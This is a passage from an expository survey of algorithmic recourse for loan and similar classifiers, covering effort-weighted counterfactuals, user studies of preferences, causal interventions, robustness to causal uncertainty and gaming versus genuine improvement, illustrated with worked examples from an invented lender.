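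People seem to notice when a method ignores these limits. In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022) showed 135 people explanations from two methods. Wachter and colleagues' method, used without any limits, often changed only a person's age. CARE was set to keep sex and race fixed and to let age only rise. Of the 135 people, 113 preferred CARE. That preference can't be attributed to the limits alone, because CARE offered five suggestions and the other method one, and everyone saw CARE first. The preference also depended on the task. Participants rated CARE's suggestions as more realistic for predictions of whether a student would pass a course, but there was no significant difference for predictions of income. Wachter and colleagues' method made the students younger but the earners older, and Spreitzer and colleagues suspect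 that people accept growing older as advice because it happens by itself.

Some limits on what people can change vary from person to person. Ustun and colleagues treated debt, savings accounts and retirement accounts as things people can change. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, object that an American with a huge student loan at a high interest rate may never manage to pay it down, and that bankruptcy rarely cancels such loans. An undocumented immigrant may be unable to open a savings account. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want panels of affected people and experts, rather than programmers, to decide what counts as actionable. Such panels would probably catch the worst mistakes, but they can only write rules for groups of people.

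### One person's limits and effort

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) divides personal circumstances into hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints are features that a particular person cannot act on, even if others can. Soft constraints are limits on how far and how easily the person can change the remaining features. For example, someone might find it easy to raise their income, but only by up to 10%, while they could raise their savings by up to 50%, but with great difficulty.

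Effort matters more when a counterfactual changes several features. If income is the only feature in question, a rise of 12 is easier than a rise of 15 for anyone, and no measure of effort is necessary. To compare plans that change different features, someone has to weigh the efforts against one another and add them up. The usual way is to give each feature its own weight in the L1 distance:

weighted distance = Σ wₖ |x′ₖ − xₖ| / sₖ

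As before, sₖ is the amount of change that counts as one unit. The weight wₖ reflects how hard this person finds one unit of change in feature k. Suppose the refused applicant at the invented lender cares for a sick parent, so that working longer hours is three times as hard as the plain distance implies:

| Plan | Plain distance | Distance with a weight of 3 on income |
|---|---|---|
| Income +6, savings +6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
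| Income +6, debt −3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Savings +6, debt −3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The plan that was the worst of the three is now the best, and it leaves income alone.

An example from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano shows, partly by accident, how much a recommendation depends on the weights. A student with a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 1200 can qualify for university by raising the average by 0.6 or the exam score by 300. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano assume that raising the average by 0.1 takes as much effort as gaining ten exam points. Raising it by 0.6 then takes as much effort as gaining 60 exam points, so the student should work on the grades. But they miscalculate the 60 as 600 and therefore recommend retaking the exam.

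Adding up the effort each change takes also assumes that the changes do not interfere with one another. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano point out that features a person can change separately may be impossible to change together. Someone could leave work and borrow money to take a master's degree, or work overtime and pay off debts, but could hardly do both at once.

The same problem affects the loan applicant. Suppose the applicant can put aside $6,000 a year in total. That is enough to pay off $4,000 of debt or to save $6,000, but the best plan in the table needs $9,000. The most useful split, $4,000 for debt and $2,000 for savings, adds 5 points and brings the score to 9, which is still a refusal. Debt and savings together looked sufficient earlier only because each had a separate limit. An integer program can easily include the missing condition, debt paid + money saved ≤ $6,000, but somebody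 has to know that both changes draw on the same money.

### Learning the weights from choices

Few people could say that a raise is three times as hard for them as saving, but most can say which of two changes is easier. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical tool from the 1950s, turns such answers into numbers. It gives each feature f a score βf for ease and assumes that

P(f is easier than g) = e^βf / (e^βf + e^βg)

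Suppose a person compares debt and income in 40 situations and finds debt easier to change in 30 of them. The probability of choosing debt is then 0.75, which makes e^β three times as large for debt as for income. With many features, a program looks for the β scores that best fit all the answers at once. The cost of changing a feature is −β. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020) proposed getting the comparisons from experts. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, proposed asking the people who need recourse.

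They also prove that ranking the features from easiest to hardest is not enough. In their example, a 28-year-old can get a loan either by asking for $10,000 instead of $12,000 and waiting until age 31, or by moving to a suburb and raising their income from $2,000 to $3,000. If e^β is 10 for the loan amount, 3 for the address, 2 for income and 1 for age, the first plan has a 55% chance of being the easier one. If the address and income score 9 and 8 instead, the order is the same but the chance falls to 32%. When each plan mixes an easy change with a hard one, the ranking alone does not determine which plan is easier.

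To get these percentages, Rawal and Lakkaraju take every pair made up of one feature from each plan and average the probabilities. This formula can wrongly rate a plan as easier when it gains another task. With the first set of numbers, waiting has a 33% chance of being easier than raising income. If the plan also involves asking for a smaller loan, its chance rises to 58%, because the second task is easy and raises the average.

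Adding up the costs instead avoids this, but the totals then depend on the zero point of the scores, which has to be set by convention. The model depends only on differences between scores, so adding 1 to every β would fit the answers equally well, but it would lower the cost of a one-feature plan by 1 and that of a three-feature plan by 3. Comparisons between features therefore cannot determine whether one hard change is worse than three easy ones, which a person choosing between a single-feature and a multi-feature counterfactual needs to know.

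People may also struggle to compare features in isolation, especially ones that nobody can change. Rawal and Lakkaraju therefore suggest asking people to choose between two complete plans. They count each choice as a win for every feature in the chosen plan over every feature in the other. In a simulation with 20 features, they could recover the original scores from such choices. But the simulated people chose by the same averaging formula, so the result is little evidence of how real people choose.

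### What people choose

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues tested the method on people in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025). They generated 100,000 imaginary loan applicants with five features (income, credit score, employment type, education and loan amount) and trained a decision tree to approve or refuse them.

In a pilot study, 20 people recruited online each saw 20 refused applications, with two ways to get each one approved. One option was closer under plain proximity, and the other was closer under weights the researchers had set by judging how hard each feature was to change. Participants chose the option favoured by plain proximity in about 63% of cases and the one favoured by sparsity, which changes fewer features, in about 69%. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that neither proximity nor sparsity captures what people want. But the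 researchers' weights always favoured the option that plain proximity did not, and participants chose that option only about 36% of the time, which is less often than chance. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence against weights based on researchers' guesses about effort than against plain proximity.

The participants also disagreed about which features were easiest to change. One ranked the credit score second easiest of the five and another ranked it hardest, so no single set of weights could fit both rankings.

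In the main study, 41 people completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they chose between two plans in each of 25 imagined refusals, and Choudhury and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices. In the second, they considered 15 new refusals and chose between a plan that suited the weights from their own model and one that was closer under plain proximity. Participants chose the plan suited to their weights 80.2% of the time on average. Thirty-one people did so at least 70% of the time, and only two chose the closer plan in most cases.

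This is good evidence that weights learned from one set of choices predict choices in another, at least between pairs of plans that the two measures rank differently. It is less clear what the weights mean, because the Bradley-Terry model ignored the size of each change, whereas the weighted distance multiplies each weight by that size. Many participants probably came from one university, since Choudhury and colleagues recruited through student mailing lists and personal contacts. The participants also didn't have to carry out any of the plans.

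In the second interview, the interviewer also looked for each person's threshold for a feature, the largest change they would accept. If someone preferred raising their income from $5,000 to $5,500 over asking for a smaller loan, the interviewer kept raising the target by $500 until the person switched to the smaller loan or rejected both plans. Most of the reasons people gave were practical. One person would not try to raise their credit score above 780 because that would take years of on-time payments. Another could not raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Round numbers made no difference, although Choudhury and colleagues had expected people to like them.

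One two-step model combines thresholds and weights. A person first discards any plan that exceeds one of their thresholds, then chooses the remaining plan with the smallest weighted distance. The first step matters most for plans with many changes, because a single change beyond its threshold rules out the whole plan, however easy the others are. A weighted sum alone would let the easy changes make up for the impossible one.

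Choudhury and colleagues report that the model correctly predicted people's choices in 27 of 32 cases (84.4%). The cases come from the same study that suggested the model, and Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy may partly reflect overfitting. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. Of the 369 cases participants saw, these 32 were the ones in which both plans were within the person's thresholds, so the figure measures the accuracy of only the second step.

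### Willingness to act

A person can choose the better of two plans without being willing to carry it out. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, recruited 362 workers in Japan who were interested in a car loan and had them apply for an imaginary one. The participants filled in a profile with 16 features, including education, position, working hours and best score in an English test. Two weeks later, every participant received a refusal and five plans based on the profiles of people who earned more. One plan made as few changes as possible, one stayed as close as possible to the participant's profile, and three were random. Some plans changed a single feature and others changed more than ten.

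Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out. Ratings of reasonableness were not significantly related to the number or size of the changes. Some people found small changes hard to believe. One, whose plan was to go from junior college to university, asked, "That's it?" Others took long lists of changes as a fair account of their shortcomings.

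The design makes this result hard to interpret. The imaginary lender refused any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, and everyone had asked for a third of their income. Income was not among the 16 features, so none of the plans mentioned the reason for the refusal. A participant would have been right to doubt that two more hours of telework would secure the loan. *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection* (Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima, 2025), a later paper by the same group, proposes choosing features by their relevance to the decision criteria instead of minimising distance alone.

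Willingness to act depended on distance. It was highest for the smallest changes, fell as plans became longer or more demanding, and then levelled off. One participant would have changed their working hours "in a heartbeat", while another did not want to "change various things just to apply for a loan". Beyond a certain length, people probably had no intention of following the plan, so further changes made little difference. Tominaga and colleagues recommend a firm upper limit on distance. For multi-feature counterfactuals, this pattern means that the first few additional changes may discourage people the most, and that shortening a plan from twelve changes to nine may not make people any more willing to act.

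These studies are still rare. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, write that nobody had seriously benchmarked measures of effort from both a computational and a human perspective.

### Letting people set the terms

A system can ask people what they are able to change instead of inferring it. Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023), in *GAM Coach*, built a website that suggests plans to refused loan applicants. A first suggestion might be to borrow $9,000 less and switch from renting to a mortgage, which few people would do just to get a loan. Applicants can say how difficult each feature is to change, what range of values they would accept, and the most features they are willing to change. The program then looks for new plans, and applicants can adjust the settings until one suits them.

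The program is an extension of Ustun and colleagues' integer program to models that are not weighted sums. GAM stands for generalised additive model, which has a score of the form

score = base + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each f is a lookup table that gives the points for each range of values, and some tables cover two features together. The new version adds an on/off variable for each pair of changes, which is on only when both changes are made, so the search can account for the joint effect of two features and still find the exact best plan.

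In one test, 41 people recruited online imagined that a lender had refused them. They preferred the plans they had customised to the generic ones. They also found patterns in the model that puzzled them, which suggests that such a tool could reveal a model's faults as well as a way around them. People may like a plan better just because they helped make it. Wang and colleagues caution that a real lender would need further research with financial and legal experts and the people affected.

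The more limits people set, the harder it becomes to find a plan. Budde and colleagues measured this on computer-generated loan data modelled on the German credit data. People could generally change four features (income, savings, loan amount and loan duration), but the researchers randomly ruled out changes to some of these for each person. They compared a slow grid search, which accepted only plausible results, with a fast neural network, which favoured plausible results but did not require them. A result counted as plausible if the new combination of values was at least as likely in the data as the person's original one.

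| Features each person could change | Approved, grid search | Approved, neural network | Plausible, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With two features left, the grid search found approvals for only about half of the people. The network still found approvals for nearly everyone, but more than half of its results were implausible. The average distance changed much less, from 0.057 to 0.077 for the grid search, but this average again includes only successful searches.

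Preferences limit recourse less than prohibitions do. When people ranked all four features by difficulty and ruled none out, the grid search found plans for as many people as before. The share of plans that included a person's least preferred changes fell from 61.4% to between 38.7% and 49.2%, but the plans became about a quarter longer by plain distance. The network avoided unwanted changes almost entirely, but its share of plausible results dropped from 88.6% to between 53% and 63%.

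The ranges reflect a choice that the ranking leaves open. Budde and colleagues turn a rank s, from 1 for the easiest feature to S for the hardest, into a weight:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) × ((s − 1) / (S − 1))^α

With four features and weights from 1 to 7, α = 1 gives 1, 3, 5 and 7, while α = 2 gives 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7. Whoever runs the system chooses α. That choice is an assumption because, as Rawal and Lakkaraju pointed out, the order of the features does not determine their costs.

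A ranking also doesn't show whether a person cannot change a feature or would just rather not. A person who puts income last because they are too ill to work may still get a plan that requires them to earn more. Budde and colleagues conclude that a system should collect both preferences and limits. Their figures come from randomly drawn preferences, so they show how limits affect a search, but not how many limits real applicants have.

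### From feature values to acts

A person may not know how to carry out a plan even when it is within all their limits. Naggita, Walter and Blum (2024), in *Learning Actionable Counterfactual Explanations in Large State Spaces*, give the example of a person who wants a healthier waist-to-hip ratio. An ordinary counterfactual would have them raise their dietary fibre from 4.1 to 50.11 grams and their iron from 4.08 to 42.73 milligrams, and change several other nutrients by equally exact amounts. People don't shop for food this way, so Naggita and colleagues propose recommending actions instead, such as eating a certain food, each of which changes many features by known amounts.

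If the classifier is a weighted sum, an integer program can choose the acts:

minimise Σ costⱼ aⱼ, subject to Σ aⱼ (w · eⱼ) ≥ the shortfall in points

Here aⱼ is 1 if the plan includes act j and 0 otherwise, eⱼ lists the act's effect on every feature, and w · eⱼ is the number of points those effects are worth. The program counts each act's cost once, however many features the act changes.

When each feature only has to pass a threshold, the task becomes a set cover problem, which means finding the least burdensome set of acts that together meet every requirement. In one example, a patient fails five requirements of a health check, and two acts are listed as meeting all five. Collecting a prescription meets the blood pressure and cholesterol requirements, and a keto diet meets those for fruit, vegetables and weight. The method depends heavily on a correct list of effects, and this one is questionable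 because a keto diet excludes most fruit.

Sparsity doesn't measure how much a person has to do. Suppose the loan applicant, who can put aside 6 thousand dollars a year, moves in with relatives and saves another 4 thousand in rent. The applicant can then pay off 4 thousand of debt and save 6 thousand, which brings the score to 11. The counterfactual changes two features, but the applicant makes one decision. Raising income by 6 thousand changes only one feature, but it may require a training course, a job search and a longer commute.

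The same act can also suit more than one person. Two applicants for a research job with three and four years of coding experience would get different ordinary counterfactuals, although the same training programme might help both. However, someone has to compile the acts, their costs and their effects. Naggita and colleagues suggest learning from records of what worked for similar people, such as a school counsellor's past recommendations. Lenders may have few such records, because they see applicants' data when they apply but not what they do between applications.

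### Who should have to change?

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the fullest ethical argument for recourse. People make plans in which each step depends on the one before. A loan pays for a car, the car makes a better job possible, and the job supports a family. A refusal that nobody can reverse upsets the whole plan, and a person who expects such refusals has little reason to plan at all. Recourse is therefore valuable even to people who never use it, just as a friend's loyalty is valuable before any trouble arises. The argument does not require a particular moral theory. Kantians, for example, can reach the same conclusion from human dignity, which they base on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life.

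On this view, advice that a person cannot follow lacks what makes recourse valuable. It can also do harm, because it suggests that people who do not follow it have only themselves to blame. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose an upper limit on effort. If even the easiest plan exceeds that limit, the lender would still show it but would say that it is probably too burdensome to recommend. They also want relatives or appointed representatives to be able to act for people who cannot act for themselves. Because records contain errors, each notice should tell applicants how to appeal if the suggested values already describe them.

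Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, object that recourse shifts responsibility from the institution to the person it refused. They imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of age. The bank could say that the applicant would have got the loan if they were five to ten years younger, or if they had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. Only the second explanation is actionable, but it hides the main reason and presents the refusal as a problem for the applicant to solve. They compare the bank to a landlord whose building burned because of illegal materials, but who tells the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls.

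The objection is strongest when the decision is unfair, because an actionable counterfactual leaves out the features, such as age and race, that would reveal the unfairness. It doesn't show that recourse is worthless, since a bank could give both statements. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue only that understanding should come before advice. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, partly separate the two by treating recourse as a recommendation rather than an explanation. They would judge it by the capability approach, an ethical theory concerned with what people are really able to do and be.

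Personal limits can make the burden of recourse unequal even if the classifier treats everyone alike. Budde and colleagues assigned race at random to the people in their loan data, so race was unrelated to income, savings or the decision. They let each person change only two features, more often income and savings for white applicants and more often loan amount and duration for the others. This alone created racial gaps in the difficulty and plausibility of recourse, which did not show up when the analysis assumed that everyone could change all four features. The scenario is artificial, but it shows that an audit of average distances can miss an inequality in what people are able to change.

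Venkatasubramanian and Alfano anticipate the complaint that recourse burdens those with the least time, money and energy. They reply that recourse already exists and that the wealthy have most of it, since they can hire a lawyer to cancel a parking ticket or call in favours to get a job. In their view, society can offer recourse to everyone else and still tackle the causes of insecurity. This addresses the objection that recourse is a distraction, but not that it leaves all the work to the person refused. Their upper limit on effort may be more useful for the second objection. A lender could count how many applicants would need to exceed that limit, and a high number would be a reason to change the system instead of expecting the applicants to change.

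## What if changing one feature also changes others?

Without the one-year limits, the refused applicant's closest counterfactual under L1 raises income from 30 to 42 and leaves savings at 2. But a person who earns $12,000 more a year will probably save some of it. Most methods for finding counterfactuals ignore this and assume a person can change each feature without changing the others. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, call this the assumption of independently manipulable features.

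Assuming that features change independently is harmless when a counterfactual only describes a decision, but it misleads people who read a list of target values as a list of things to do. "Income 36, savings 8" looks like two tasks, although changing income may produce part of the change in savings. Features not on the list also have to stay the same, and the person may have to act to keep them that way.

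In an example from Plečko and colleagues, a lender approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. One refused person has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, so a raise of 0.5 would be enough if spending stayed the same. Suppose instead that spending grows by α for every unit of extra income. Each unit then widens the gap by only 1 − α, and the person needs a raise of

0.5 / (1 − α)

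If α is 0.5, the raise needed is 1, twice what the counterfactual advised. If α is 0.8, it is 2.5. If α is 1 or more, no raise will be enough.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model describes such effects with one equation for each feature. Suppose that the loan applicant's savings rise by 0.5 for every 1 of extra income, and that debt has no connection with either:

- income = u₁
- debt = u₂
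- savings = 0.5 × income + u₃

The u terms are background factors, which cover everything else that influences a feature, such as qualifications, rent or a past illness. Researchers often draw the model as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The graph here has a single arrow, from income to savings, so a raise increases savings, but a gift that increases savings does not change income. The Mahalanobis distance does not reflect this direction.

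An intervention sets a feature to a new value from outside the model. Computing its effect on one person takes three steps.

1. Work out the person's background factors from their present data. The applicant's income of 30 would give savings of 15, but the actual figure is 2, so u₃ is −13.
2. Replace the equation of the feature the person acts on. For a raise of 8, the first equation becomes "income = 38".
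3. Recalculate all the features with the same background factors. Savings become 0.5 × 38 − 13 = 6, and debt stays at 12.

The score is then 19 − 12 + 3 = 10, just enough for approval. Each extra thousand dollars of income now adds 0.75 points instead of 0.5, so a raise of $8,000 has the same effect as a raise of $12,000 did when savings stayed fixed.

| What the applicant does | Income | Debt | Savings | Score |
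|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Raises income by 8 | 38 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Raises income by 6 | 36 | 12 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Raises income by 6 and cuts debt by 1.5 | 36 | 10.5 | 5 | 10 |

With income capped at +6, the raise adds 4.5 points, and paying off $1,500 of debt adds the rest. The applicant takes only these two actions, although three features change in the last row.

An applicant who acts on the closest counterfactual may also do more than necessary. Within the year's limits, that counterfactual has an income of 36 and savings of 8. The raise alone would bring savings to 5, so the applicant would need to save only 3 more. Someone who treated the two changes as separate tasks and saved an extra 6 would end up with savings of 11 and a score of 11.5.

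This calculation assumes that extra saving adds to the effect of the raise. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi and colleagues call such acts additive interventions and contrast them with structural ones, which cut a feature off from its usual causes. Borrowing from relatives to increase a bank balance is additive, because the person can go on saving out of their salary. Growing rice in a heated greenhouse is structural, because the altitude of the field no longer affects the temperature. The three steps above use a structural intervention. For an additive one, step 2 keeps the old equation and adds the amount of the change to it. Before the search begins, someone has to decide which kind applies to each feature.

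### The cheapest set of acts

Karimi and colleagues propose to search for acts directly, instead of finding a counterfactual first and then working out how to reach it. Their formula for minimal interventions is:

minimise cost(A)

subject to

- h(x′) ≠ h(x)
- x′ = F_A(F⁻¹(x))
- A is feasible and x′ is plausible

Here x is the person's current data, A is a set of acts, and h is the classifier's decision. F⁻¹(x) recovers the background factors, as in step 1, and F_A computes the features that result from the acts, as in steps 2 and 3. Unlike the distances described earlier, which count every difference between x and x′, this formula counts only the acts and not the changes that follow from them.

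In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a person with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank applies for a loan. The lender requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000, and the applicant is $25,000 short. An ordinary counterfactual would be a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which brings the total to 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. This result changes both features and looks farther from the applicant's present data than the $30,000 balance does, yet it takes about half the effort by the researchers' measure, which divides each change by the range of the feature.

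They also prove that, if the causal model is correct, the minimal intervention (the set of acts that gets the desired result with the least effort) never takes more effort than acts copied from a counterfactual. To see how much effort this might save, they took four features of the German credit data and estimated the causal equations by linear regression. For one 32-year-old man, the closest counterfactual was to wait six years. The minimal intervention was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan from 24 months to 22. This plan involved two acts instead of one, but by their measure it took 42% less effort. For 50 refused applicants, acts copied from counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than minimal interventions when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

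The theorem already establishes which method would have the lower cost, so these figures show only the size of the difference. They also depend on the estimated equations being right and on a cost formula that assigns a cost to getting older, as if it were an action.

A causal model also distinguishes features that nobody can change, such as race, from features that people can change only indirectly, such as a credit score, which may rise when salary or savings do. A simple list of limits would treat both as fixed and so exclude plans that improve the credit score indirectly. Budde and colleagues make a similar distinction between people who can increase their savings by selling possessions and people who can only do so by earning more. They add that causal methods often recommend fewer acts by choosing features that influence many others, but that these features may be the hardest to change.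 An applicant may therefore be unable to carry out a plan even though it has fewer acts.

### When nobody knows the causal model

This approach needs the right equations, which lenders rarely have. Plečko and colleagues think methods that need a complete causal model are too demanding for most practical uses. Data on past applicants cannot supply such a model, because they show which features occur together but generally not which causes which. A wrong model can also give worse advice than no model, for example if it misses a hidden common cause, or confounder. Perhaps family wealth leads to both higher income and more savings among the invented lender's applicants, but a raise by itself adds nothing to savings. The raise of 8 would then bring the score only to 8, and the lender would refuse the applicant again, whereas the ordinary advice of a raise of 12 would have worked.

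Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if an act affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee its result without the true equations, whatever data they have. Plečko and colleagues give a simple example with two models that no data can tell apart. Suppose a person's test result without a course is u, a background factor equally likely to be positive or negative, and the course adds 1 point on average. The result with the course is 1 + u in one model and 1 − u in the other, where people who would have done well without the course do badly with it. Both models predict the same spread of results, even in a randomised experiment, because nobody takes the test both with and without the course in identical circumstances. A person who scored 0.5 without the course would score 1.5 with it under the first model and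 0.5 under the second. If the pass mark is 1, advising this person to take the course helps only if the first model is true.

Karimi and colleagues therefore aim for a high chance of success instead of a guarantee. They assume that someone can draw the causal graph and that there are no hidden common causes, but not that anyone knows the equations. One of their methods averages over many possible equations that fit the data, which gives a range of likely results for each act. The act must then satisfy

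average output ≥ 0.5 + γ × (standard deviation of the output)

where the classifier approves at 0.5 and a larger γ demands a wider safety margin.

This method still assumes that background factors add to the other effects in each equation. The alternative drops that assumption and estimates the average outcome of the act for similar people, meaning those who share the person's values for all the features that the act cannot affect. The average can mislead, though. The average applicant at the invented lender has an income of 38 and savings of 8. By the same equation, people with an income of 36.7 have savings of about 7.3 on average, so a raise of 6.7 looks sufficient for someone with a debt of 12. But the refused applicant saves less than most people at any income and would have only 5.3, for a score of 9, so the advice would fail without a safety margin.

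Karimi and colleagues tested both methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features, including education, income, savings and loan size. They wrote the simulation's equations themselves, so they could check whether each recommended action would have led to approval. The costs in the table are percentages of the features' ranges.

| How the method predicts the effects of acts | Logistic regression: success | Cost | Neural network: success | Cost | Random forest: success | Cost |
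|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 11.0 | 100% | 15.2 |
| Best-fitting straight lines | 19% | 15.4 | 80% | 11.0 | 94% | 15.6 |
| Best-fitting curves | 41% | 15.6 | 87% | 11.1 | 92% | 15.1 |
| Average over many equations | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 11.7 | 100% | 16.3 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 | 95% | 12.0 | 100% | 17.9 |

With logistic regression, recommendations based on one estimated set of equations failed for most people, even though they required almost the same effort as recommendations based on the true equations. Averaging over many sets of equations eliminated the failures but required about 14% more effort than using the true equations. Part of this success comes from the safety margin, since lower values of γ, which sets the margin, led to more failures.

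These tests supplied the correct causal graph, which real lenders may not have. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that assuming there are no hidden common causes can also be unrealistic. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) deals with the case where several graphs fit the data equally well. In its mortgage example, the data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. Setting both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs, because neither value then depends on which one affects the other.

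This is a reason to prefer plans with several actions when the causal model is in doubt. Similarly, a loan applicant who makes sure to reach both an income of 36 and savings of 8 will be approved whether or not a raise increases savings. A lender could suggest the actions most likely to work and give the target values, so that applicants could check whether they had reached them before reapplying.

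However, a plan that works under every graph may not exist. In a simulation with 20 features and 20 possible graphs, Li and colleagues found such plans for 341 of 1,000 people, and 251 of those plans worked under the true equations. When a plan had to work under only 80% of the graphs, they found one for 436 people, but only 184 of those plans worked. Under this looser rule, a plan can fail under up to four graphs, including the true one.

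In the loan simulation by Li and colleagues, each plan raised just one feature, and the results depended heavily on which features applicants could change directly. With four candidate graphs, the search found a plan that satisfied all four for 93.7% of applicants if they could increase savings directly, and for 20.0% if they could not. The researchers assume that the true graph is among the candidates and that nothing important is missing from the data.

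Even a perfect model of the present may not predict the outcome of the next application. Plečko and colleagues describe a student who skips office hours, scores 0 and needs 1 to pass. Attending would add exactly 1 point, so the student would pass if everything else stayed the same. But sleep and stress vary between exams, and allowing for this lowers the chance of passing to one half. They split the background factors into a fixed part, such as ability, and a part that can change. Records of the same people before and after they acted can be used to estimate how much carries over. Such records address the uncertainty better than refitting a model to data with only one application per person, but they have to be collected first.

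### Winning approval without becoming a better risk

A lender uses a classifier to predict who will repay, but an applicant can change the classifier's decision without changing whether they will repay. For example, the refused applicant could borrow 12 thousand dollars from a relative until the lender has checked the account. Their savings would show as 14 thousand dollars and their score would be 10, but they would be no more likely to repay.

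*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the decision, from improvement, a change in the real outcome. In its example, a hospital admits visitors without a recent test if a classifier predicts that they do not have Covid. Because the classifier relies on symptoms, a visitor with a cough could take cough drops and be admitted, but they would be just as infectious and patients would be less safe. Minimal interventions do not prevent this, because their causal model covers how features affect one another but not the outcome that the classifier predicts.

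König and colleagues add the outcome to the model and change the condition that an act must meet:

minimise cost(a)

subject to P(good outcome after act a, given the person's data) ≥ γ

Here γ is the required chance of improvement, not the safety margin above. Since only causes of the outcome can improve it, the method recommends a vaccination and never cough drops. Improvement does not automatically bring approval, so they also derive a lower limit for the chance of acceptance:

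chance of acceptance ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

where t is the classifier's threshold. With a 95% chance of improvement and a threshold of 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 90%. The limit holds only if the classifier still predicts accurately after people have acted.

König and colleagues compared their method with ordinary counterfactuals and with minimal interventions on four simulated datasets. In the three where people could fool the classifier with little effort, both older methods produced almost no improvement. In a hiring example, the older methods recommended that every applicant change their profile on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for instance by adding more contributions. The new method recommended getting a degree or work experience, which took more effort. When other classifiers, trained on the same data and about equally accurate, made the decisions, they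 often rejected people who had followed the older methods' recommendations, but acceptance rates for the new method hardly changed.

Plans with several changes can mix improvement with deception. If the loan applicant earns 6 more and borrows 6 from a relative, and the raise adds nothing to savings, the score is exactly 10. The raise may make repayment more likely, but the approval depends on borrowed money. A lender would not see this by looking at the combination as a whole, and would have to check whether each change affects repayment.

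Deception can also undermine the advice for later applicants. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who raise their credit scores by opening credit card accounts they do not need. If many do so, the feature predicts repayment less well, the lender retrains its model, and the recommended action stops working. They propose training the model to account for people's likely responses, and report that on credit data this reduces the incentive for such tricks. They again assume a known causal model and consider only scores that are weighted sums.

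König and colleagues' results likewise assume correct causal knowledge. The outcome may also be vague, as in hiring, where people disagree about what makes a good employee. Improvement also doesn't help someone who was unjustifiably refused. For example, a classifier might keep a person out of an event because of a chance association between Covid and their country of origin. König and colleagues would also show that person an ordinary counterfactual with a different country, so that they can contest the decision.

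## Does the advice still hold if it is followed in part, in steps or late?

Suppose the invented lender tells the refused applicant to raise income by 6 and savings by 6, and the applicant manages only one of the two. The score rises from 4 to 7, and the lender refuses again, as it always does when an applicant makes only some of the changes in an irreducible set. The applicant has made up half of the shortfall, but whether that helps depends on which changes the next explanation lists.

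### Doing part of a plan

Some people stop early because they have to, as when they can pay off only two of four credit cards. Others take a chance that a monthly raise of $800 will be enough when the recommendation was $1,000, or misread a bulleted list of required changes as a list of alternatives. In *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhou (2023) asks whether such people end up doing more work in total than people who complete the first plan.

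In Zhou's model, a person with effort level u moves each numeric value a fraction u of the way to its target and makes each recommended change of category with probability u. The person then applies again. If the lender rejects them, they receive a new explanation based on their new data and repeat the process until they are approved. The total cost is the sum of all the changes, including any that the person later undoes.

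Zhou proves that stopping early never raises the total cost if every explanation describes the closest counterfactual under L1 or a similar distance. A step towards the target shortens the remaining distance by its full length. It can't bring any other counterfactual closer by more than that, so the original target stays the closest. A loan applicant who has already raised income by 6 would hear that saving 6 is still the best way to finish, at a cost of 1.2, compared with 1.5 for paying off 3 of debt. The same holds for a lender that always picks the closest case from a fixed list of approved borrowers.

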